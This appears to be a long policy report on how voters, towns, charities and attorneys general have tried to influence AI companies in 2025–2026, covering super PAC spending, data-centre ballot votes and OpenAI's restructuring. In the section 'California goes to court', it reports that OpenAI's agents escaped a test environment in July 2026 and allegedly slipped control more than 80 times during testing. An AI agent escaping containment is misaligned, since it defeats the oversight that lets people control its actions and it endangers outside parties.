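| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
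| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |

Most of these figures are from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. A Democrat won every race in the table, whichever side of the AI debate had paid for advertisements. Public First lost in Alabama, where it had backed a Republican, and won in Colorado, where it had opposed one. Because voters turned against the president's party that year, we can't infer much from these results about how AI money affects elections.

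They are also weaker evidence about AI as an issue than some headlines suggested. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters". We can't tell whether this hurt them without knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, which may also have been high, since Republicans were generally much friendlier to data centres than Democrats. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Public First had an obvious interest in saying so.

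Super PACs can make almost any election look like a success by backing likely winners. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which announced that it had won about 92% of its races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing candidates, including tens of millions of dollars in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

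Spending on candidates who would win anyway may still buy influence. A member of Congress in a safe seat doesn't need $150,000 of advertising, but she will probably remember who bought it when a bill reaches her committee. Money may also have more effect in primaries, where turnout is low and voters know less about the candidates. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (May 2026) concluded that AI and crypto groups had largely succeeded in boosting their preferred candidates, though some of those candidates would have won anyway.

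Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future nevertheless finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. The companies also kept their lobbyists, and SB 53 lost its outside audits during negotiations over the text, well before any voter could react.

### California's ballot initiatives

Californians can avoid the problem of salience by voting on a law directly. Anyone who collects enough signatures (546,651 for an ordinary law in 2026) can put one on the statewide ballot. But organisers usually have to spend millions of dollars on paid signature collectors, so this route also favours those with money.

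In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to protect children from chatbots after lobbyists for OpenAI and other companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Common Sense Media, a children's charity that had co-sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot initiative that would have banned some AI systems for children. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI filed a rival initiative that largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both initiatives, the one with more votes would prevail.

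In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals. The joint version would require companies to estimate users' ages and forbid both advertising aimed at children and chatbots that simulate romance with children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The threat of a vote had therefore led OpenAI to accept stronger rules than it had first proposed. Some advocates told LAist that OpenAI had probably negotiated to avoid a ban.

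One of Common Sense's concessions in the merger was a higher threshold for amending the law. Its own initiative would have let a simple majority of legislators amend the law later, while OpenAI's required two-thirds (Ballotpedia, 2025). The merged measure kept the two-thirds requirement, which a critic interviewed by LAist said would make it very hard to strengthen the law as chatbots changed. According to EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the measure, a group of charities asked OpenAI to drop it because it limited families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies writing their own rules.

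Two other campaigners had much less bargaining power. Poornima Ramarao, whose late son Suchir Balaji had worked at OpenAI, proposed a state board to oversee research charities that had turned into businesses. It got as far as an official title in February 2026 (California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0032A1* (2026)), which allowed her to start collecting signatures. Alexander Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat charter business, wrote his proposals with help from chatbots but without a lawyer. One would have created a commission to oversee AI companies that are public benefit corporations. OpenAI asked the state's political watchdog to investigate his connections to the technology industry and to the group behind Ramarao's measure, which he said he had never heard of. He gave up, telling reporters he had been naive to try (SFist (2026)).

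OpenAI was entitled to ask who was behind a law aimed at it, and voters would want to know too. But a complaint costs a large company very little, and it can be enough to stop a man who has no lawyer.

### Brussels

Super PACs have no real counterpart in elections to the European Parliament, and many EU countries cap or ban corporate donations to parties. Companies in the EU rely more on lobbying. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the declarations in the EU's transparency register and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying and had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the Parliament's 720 members. The two groups campaign against corporate influence, but the companies supplied the figures. The total covers the whole digital industry, so it is not comparable with Issue One's count of 11 American companies.

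The Dutch research group SOMO argues, in a summary by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that technology companies also have an advantage no earlier lobby had, because they run the platforms on which people discuss politics. Industry also had more access to officials than civil society did while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 were with civil society.

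## Does blocking a data centre give citizens a say over AI?

A developer has to ask several local bodies before building a large data centre. If the site is farmland, the town council or county must rezone it. The power company has to connect the data centre to the grid, sometimes with a state regulator's approval, and the cooling system may need water from the local utility. Most developers also want tax relief. Each request gives residents a meeting to attend and an official to persuade, often one who won office by a few hundred votes. No American official has to approve the training of a new model, so residents have no comparable decision to fight.

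### Port Washington's campaign

Port Washington is a small city on Lake Michigan, north of Milwaukee. In early 2025 its residents learned that a developer wanted the farmland at the edge of town for data centres. On 19 August the city made an agreement with Vantage Data Centers for a $15 billion campus. According to Ballotpedia, the campus would have four buildings on 670 acres and need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. In October, two months after the agreement, OpenAI and Oracle announced that they would use the campus.

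Residents complained about secrecy, noise, rising electricity rates and the use of fresh water, according to Construction Owners, a trade publication. They were too late to stop the agreement, so they challenged how the city would finance the next one. Wisconsin cities can create a tax incremental district, in which the city helps pay for a development and recovers the money from the extra property tax on the new buildings. State law also lets residents propose a local law by petition. If enough sign, the council must either pass it unchanged or put it to a public vote.

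The petitioners wanted to require voter approval for any such district with a starting value or project costs of $10 million or more. A Milwaukee business association sued to block the measure, arguing that it might conflict with state law. Voters passed it on 7 April 2026 by 2,710 to 1,371 (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). Katzenberger (2026) reports that supporters saw it as a blueprint for the rest of the country (*Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). But the measure restricted only future projects, so OpenAI kept its campus.

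In December 2023, supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield for data centres. Neighbours sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. One of the developers, QTS, abandoned the project in July 2026, according to S&P Global.

Many petitions never reach the ballot. According to Ballotpedia, the town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the properties, and a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre.

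### The votes of 3 November 2026

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Ohio had 21 measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026).

| Kind of decision | Where |
|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Urbana and Piqua, Ohio; Edgewater, Florida |
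| Ban on data centres using more than 25 megawatts | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio |
| Voter approval for projects above $450 million | A former car-industry site in Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Refusal to open an area to data centres | Eldorado Valley, Nevada |
| Advisory vote against data centres | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey |

These votes gave residents very different amounts of power. A ban in a city charter binds the council, but an advisory vote is closer to consultation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, because the council can still approve the project.

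In all, 77% of voters rejected data centre development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). But towns that are happy with their data centres have little reason to hold a vote, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, so the votes mostly took place where opponents were already organised.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, but its vote was a weaker endorsement of data centres than it looks. The town's council had approved a $3 billion data centre in 2025 after heated public hearings, according to Route Fifty's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025). The extra review that voters rejected in November would have covered industrial projects of all kinds, and the town had already made its main decision about data centres by then.

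Voters went furthest in Piqua, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that residents passed the ban and also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the data centre. Residents have no power to recall Meta's directors.

### Statewide moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary ban, usually meant to give officials time to write rules. New York's legislature passed one in June 2026 by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July, Governor Hochul issued an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for one year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. It was the first statewide moratorium in the country.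 New York gave up fairly little by imposing it, because the state had hardly any large data centres, as Izaguirre (2026) points out in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. The order still mattered, because requests to connect data centres to the state's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts.

Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium. Its legislators approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after they declined to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The state did end its tax incentives for data centres. Similar bills had failed in six other states by July.

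Texas matters much more to frontier AI. Construction is under way there on a 1.8-gigawatt site for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, and a 6.4-gigawatt site meant mostly for Anthropic. In September, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, wants a moratorium until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. How much of that capacity they stop will depend on what the new governors do in office and how many projects already have permits.

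### Counting what opponents have stopped

Relae, a climate services company, found that community opposition stopped 16 American data centre projects between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments formally refused seven of them, zoning bans ended four and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a dollar figure for the same quarter that is twice Relae's. Its researchers survey public officials and read regulatory filings and local news. They think their total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose a cost. A third count, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, includes delays as well as cancellations.

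| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relae | Stopped by community opposition | July to September 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Heatmap | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | July to September 2026 | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | January to September 2026 | At least $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January to March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion |
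| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion |

The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap and Data Center Watch both sell research on local opposition, so they have some interest in making it look serious. Projects cancelled after opposition were also not necessarily cancelled because of it. In February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the data centres due to open in 2026 to miss their dates. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment among the causes, alongside local opposition.

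Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts about $3 trillion of American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Even Heatmap's total for cancellations is less than a tenth of that, though cancellations were accelerating.

### The Netherlands, Ireland and Chile

Dutch opponents stopped one of the largest data centre projects in Europe. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a town east of Amsterdam, approved a Meta data centre on 166 hectares of farmland. The following March, a party that opposed it won the most seats in the local elections. Meta suspended the plan within days and dropped it that summer. By then the national government had imposed a nine-month halt on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind used by the biggest technology companies.

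In Ireland the grid operator had more influence than the voters. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the operator had refused almost all new data centre connections around Dublin for some years because it feared shortages. South Dublin's councillors voted for their own ban in 2022, but the government overruled them.

Residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, fought a Google data centre that would have drawn heavily on groundwater during a drought. A Chilean environmental court partly reversed its permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. The residents changed how the project would use water, their main complaint, but had no say in what Google would run on the machines.

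### Jobs, taxes and benefit agreements

Developers reply that data centres bring jobs and tax revenue, and that a town refusing them turns down money for its schools. President Trump said that communities opposing them "want to end up being backwards and poor" (quoted in Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

The best evidence comes from Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. In 2024 the legislature's audit commission found that building a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at the peak, but running it takes only about 50. The tax revenue can be more significant, ranging from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data centres. The commission also warned that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. So a county can gain substantial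 revenue while households elsewhere on the same grid pay more. States can also give up much of the revenue through tax exemptions. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

Mayo (2026), in *AI Data Centers*, a North Dakota State University guide, says that some of the loudest worries about data centres depend entirely on how a project is built, so residents can try to bargain with the developer. In a community benefit agreement, a developer makes enforceable promises about matters like noise, water, local hiring or payments, usually in return for support or an end to opposition. IHRB favours these agreements because they replace consultation with negotiation, but cautions that they depend heavily on a community's bargaining power.

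Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, gained very little say over AI by trying to block a data centre. Its board refused to rezone land for the project in September 2025. The developer, Related Digital, sued, and the township settled within weeks because it could not afford a long court case. It let the project go ahead in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and a community fund. OpenAI and Oracle then announced that the site would be part of their Stargate project.

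### From the building to the model

Most of the reasons residents give are about the data centre itself. One resident, Lorraine McAvoy, complained that utility customers pay for infrastructure improvements (Fortune, 2026). Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, have challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre there, where gas turbines supply some of the power. If these groups won everything they asked for, the neighbours would have cleaner air, but xAI could still train the same models.

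Some people object to what the computers are for. In Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, residents are fighting a data centre planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, partly because Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons. But American zoning law regulates land use. A council that refused a permit because it feared superintelligence would risk a lawsuit, so even opponents who worry mainly about AI have good reason to object on grounds such as water use.

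Developers can also get around a local veto. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously not to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, switched to a cooling system that needs much less water and carried on. Companies can build abroad too. OpenAI and its partners are building a Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, whose residents cannot vote out their rulers. If American vetoes sent more computing there, the public would have less control over it.

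Still, training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and if enough towns refuse to host it, a shortage could slow the whole industry. A company losing money on a stalled site might also accept conditions it would otherwise reject. Companies that lose a site have little spare capacity to turn to. In the main North American markets, vacancy fell to a record low of 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and customers had already leased 80% of the capacity under construction, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, which reports figures from the property firm CBRE.

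In the same figures, supply grew by 34% in a year, so opponents are far from causing a general slowdown. Where transformers or power limit construction, cancelling one site may just free them for another. A company that did run short of capacity could ration its customers to protect its training runs. A shortage would probably hurt newcomers more than OpenAI or Google, which already have large data centres or contracts for them, so it could leave control of frontier AI with even fewer companies.

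The claim that companies will bargain has better support. Early in 2026, as opposition spread, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to keep their data centres from raising other people's electricity bills. Microsoft added that it would not ask towns to cut its property taxes. These promises were voluntary, and the companies may have had other reasons for making them, but the promises addressed complaints that residents had been making for years. None of the three offered to test its models differently or slow their development, but residents had mostly not asked for either.

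A state legislature would have more freedom than a town council to set conditions. For example, it could make tax relief for a data centre conditional on outside audits of the models trained there, an audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53. New York's officials are using their one-year pause to study data centres' effects on the grid, water, air quality and the state's climate goals.

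## How did charities and unions contest OpenAI's restructuring?

Two state officials have some authority over OpenAI itself, because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015. A town does not, though it can refuse the company land for a data centre. When OpenAI tried to remove its business from the charity's control, a group of charities, unions and former employees pressed the two officials to stop it.

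Under the law of charitable trusts, money and property given to a charity must keep serving the charity's purpose. The directors may sell an asset, but they have to get a fair price and spend the proceeds on the same purpose. They may not give the value to investors or to themselves. If they do, the state's attorney general is responsible for taking them to court, and courts rarely let members of the public sue. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority, because OpenAI operates and holds assets there.

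Campaigners could not enforce the law themselves, but they could give evidence to both attorneys general and, because voters elect them, put public pressure on them to act. According to LAist, campaigners modelled what they wanted from OpenAI on the case of Blue Cross of California, a non-profit health insurer that became a for-profit business in the 1990s. State regulators made it give about $3 billion to two new foundations, one of which, the California Endowment, later joined the campaigners' petition.

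### Two coalitions with different aims

OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI's charity controlled the subsidiary and was to receive any profits above a cap on what investors could earn. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business, while the charity would hire staff to work on health care, education and science. The charity would have been rich but had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

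In January 2025, the San Francisco Foundation and other Californian charities asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block OpenAI's restructuring plan unless the company had all its charitable assets properly valued and reserved for public benefit. Their letter, *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), argued that the plan endangered charitable assets in an organisation that might be worth $157 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), about 60 groups filed a petition in April that obliges the attorney general to respond. The coalition became known as EyesOnOpenAI.

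The unions in the coalition included the Teamsters' political arm in California, the food workers' western council and United Domestic Workers, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. They did not represent OpenAI's staff, so they could not threaten a strike there, but they had members who vote in California.

Two weeks after the petition, a second group, Not For Private Gain, published an open letter. Its organisers included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored California's vetoed safety bill. Fortune noted that the first coalition mainly wanted the charity to receive fair value for what it gave up. Not For Private Gain thought the charity should not give up control at any price.

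The two groups could easily have ended up in conflict. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said his side was "not opposed to any conversion" in principle, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. He wanted the assets accounted for and the process to result in an independent charity. A large enough payment to such a charity would have satisfied him, but an ordinary company would still have controlled the most capable models.

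### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' profits. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the board had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) calls the coalition one of the driving forces that pushed Bonta to investigate, leading OpenAI to abandon its plan. It is doubtful that the coalition prompted the investigation. The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office was already questioning OpenAI six days before the coalition's first letter, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review the previous October. Other campaigners may have had more to do with the start of the investigation,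 since the consumer group Public Citizen had asked Bonta to look into OpenAI in January 2024. It is more plausible that the coalition helped to make OpenAI abandon the plan. Only the attorneys general could block it, but 60 organisations and a group of former employees had made it much harder for them to approve it without close scrutiny.

Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it was complying with its obligations and that many of the petition's arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It pointed out that Elon Musk was making some of the same arguments in court. OpenAI had also convened a commission to gather views on how its charity could help communities. The commission could recommend how to spend the charity's money but had no say over who controlled the company, so this was consultation in Arnstein's sense.

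### Subpoenas to the critics

OpenAI then used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven non-profit groups had received subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation, Encode and the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home at dinner time, and that OpenAI was demanding his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

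Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Musk owned a competitor, so OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out whether he was paying for a campaign against it. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode. OpenAI also did not need Calvin's correspondence with legislators to find out who was. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

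The subpoenas did not stop the campaign, and several recipients kept criticising OpenAI. But answering a subpoena takes lawyers, which a small charity may not be able to afford, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said insurers had refused to cover his group afterwards. This may have discouraged smaller groups from joining the campaign.

### The October 2025 agreement

Bonta and Jennings let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions, and Delaware's are nearly the same. The table gives the main terms. Its last column draws mostly on a September review by Not For Private Gain (2026).

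| Clause | What OpenAI agreed | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through its Class N shares, and can remove them | Kept |
| 3, 4 | The company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the OpenAI Charter | Kept |
| 7 | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or give other shares a vote on directors | No known breach |
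| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | Disputed |
| 9, 11 | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over safety decisions and can halt releases | Committee formally asked for two delays |
| 10, 14 | The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, as does at least one other director within a year | Met in September 2026 |
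| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | Unclear |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent, in the opinion of the company's board | Disputed |
| 17 | The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report by September |
| 18, 19 | OpenAI meets the attorney general's office regularly and gives 21 days' notice before changing who controls the company | No known breach |

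The Foundation's 26% stake was part of the restructuring rather than a separate clause, but Bonta's consent depended on the deal being financially fair to the charity. Fortune (2026) wrote that the charity had "ceded 74% control", which confuses two kinds of share. Ordinary shares entitle their owners to part of the company's value, while the Class N shares give the Foundation its power to choose directors. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board.

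Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) found that the company's charter also lets shareholders other than the Foundation remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's 26% stake is too small to block such a vote on its own. It could appoint the replacements, but a director would still know that investors could remove her if she annoyed them.

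The safety clauses are the strongest part of the agreement. Unlike the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' returns when they make decisions about safety and security. The committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. No American law gives a public official that power over a frontier model, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone inside a company to have it.

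Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices can tell how far these powers extend, because the agreement does not define "safety and security" and refers to an unpublished board document from September 2024 for the committee's authority. The rule against considering profit also does not explicitly cover lobbying, so OpenAI's directors can put investors first when they decide whether to oppose a safety bill.

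### What the coalitions won and lost in the deal

The outcome was substantially better than the December 2024 plan, under which the charity would have lost all control. The charity instead kept the right to appoint the board and stop a release, and the attorneys general kept a reason to supervise the company. In January 2025, press reports put the charity's stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimated was 9 to 19% of the company. The charity ended up with 26%, then worth $130 billion.

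Campaigners probably deserve less credit for the value of the charity's stake than for its continued control of OpenAI. The company's total value rose steeply during the year, and Delaware's attorney general hired an investment bank to check the terms. In February 2025, Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets the charity controlled. OpenAI refused, but the offer made $30 billion look far too low. The stake has since shrunk as a proportion of the company. If the shares OpenAI sold in its March 2026 funding round were all new, the Foundation now holds about 22%, worth some $190 billion.

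The public lost a good deal compared with the structure in place since 2019. The charity used to manage the business and now mostly oversees it. It gave up its claim to all profits above the cap, which could have been enormous if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also dropped its promise that the charity would govern AGI. In exchange, the charity received the right to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could reward the charity for speed when the public might need caution.

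EyesOnOpenAI did not get its main demand, a charity independent of the company. At the time of the deal, every director of the Foundation except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said, according to LAist. The Chronicle of Philanthropy compares OpenAI with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish maker of Ozempic and, according to OpenAI's critics, has a fully independent board.

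### The first year

A year later, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) said that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for charity control but missed their intent. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board: Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline, though the coalition calls his appointment a last-minute move. The Californian text is slightly awkward for OpenAI because it provides for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean someone already a director in 2025. Delaware's summary requires only two directors who are not on the company's board, and even the coalition agrees that Christiano counts. The clause's real weakness is that it let OpenAI comply while nine of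 the 11 directors still had duties to both bodies, and the two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

The report card is less reliable on safety. It says that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission". OpenAI did drop "safely" from the mission description in its tax filing, but the agreement preserves the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a critic of the company, found no change to it since the restructuring. The Charter also still includes long-term safety among its principles. The report card also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of the teams it names, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024.

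It also states that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the nearest clause requires only that the company supply resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation asks for little, the company can comply by giving little. Staffing matters because the committee consists of part-time directors who are supposed to check thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works for it full time. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a grant-making organisation, although the Foundation's most important power is to stop a dangerous release.

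But the committee has used that power. Kolter testified at the same trial that it had formally requested delays to two models, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the agreement was signed, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is such evidence, though the public doesn't know which risks worried the committee or whether it acted before or after the agreement.

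The coalition's complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger than its complaint about the mission. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. EyesOnOpenAI told Bonta this was "evidence of self-dealing", according to ArcaMax. Owning shares in a supplier does not make a contract improper if the directors concerned disclosed their interest and the terms were fair. But the agreement lets the company's own board decide who counts as independent, so outsiders have little assurance that anyone checked either.

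The charity has also been slow to spend. In March 2026 it announced plans to give away at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of the value of its stake. American law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, but this rule does not apply to OpenAI's foundation.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, tried to enforce the charity's purpose himself. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Winning would also have crippled a competitor of his own AI company.

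The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026), so OpenAI won without any court deciding whether it had misused a charity's assets. Musk said he would appeal.

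The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, and California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets. Bonta's agreement would be a bigger obstacle to a suit, because he promised not to object to the restructuring. But the promise was conditional on OpenAI having told him all material facts, and the trial brought out documents and testimony the public had never seen. EyesOnOpenAI wrote to him during the trial, arguing that OpenAI might have withheld important facts. It asked for an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a review of whether the board could act independently. Bonta's office later confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, but he has not reopened the agreement.

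Much of the evidence the coalitions now cite came from Musk's lawsuit. They could not have obtained it alone, because a charity without standing to sue cannot make Altman or Kolter answer questions under oath. OpenAI used the same lawsuit to demand the critics' messages.

### California goes to court

The first serious test of the safety clauses was the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. OpenAI said the Foundation's safety committee would oversee its investigation, and in August the company paused some training while it strengthened its security. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee failed to act or never had the chance.

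On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has examined these claims yet. The state wants penalties and, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), changes to the company's practices.

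The suit names the Foundation as well as the company, but its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not charity law. A public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as pollution. Bonta could bring such a case against Meta or xAI, which have never been charities. Other states have also relied on powers broader than charity law. In June, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data and the protection of children (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026), and eight sued in October over the safety of young users (Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, 2026).

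A lawyer might prefer a nuisance case because it lets Bonta concentrate on the danger to the public. To enforce the clause that puts the mission first, he might have to prove what directors were thinking when they made a decision. The agreement also does not seem to have given him the information he needed. It entitled his office to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, but he says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

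If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The Foundation's safety committee has been able to require such changes since the agreement took effect.

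## How do owners and investors limit what outsiders can win?

OpenAI's directors must put its mission ahead of profit when they make decisions about safety, because two attorneys general made that a condition of the 2025 restructuring. Directors at the other frontier companies have no such agreement, so ordinary company law determines what duties they have and to whom.

### What directors owe, and who can sue

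Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests (the duty of loyalty). Shareholders can sue directors who fail in these duties, usually on the company's behalf, but a translator who has lost her job to the company's model cannot.

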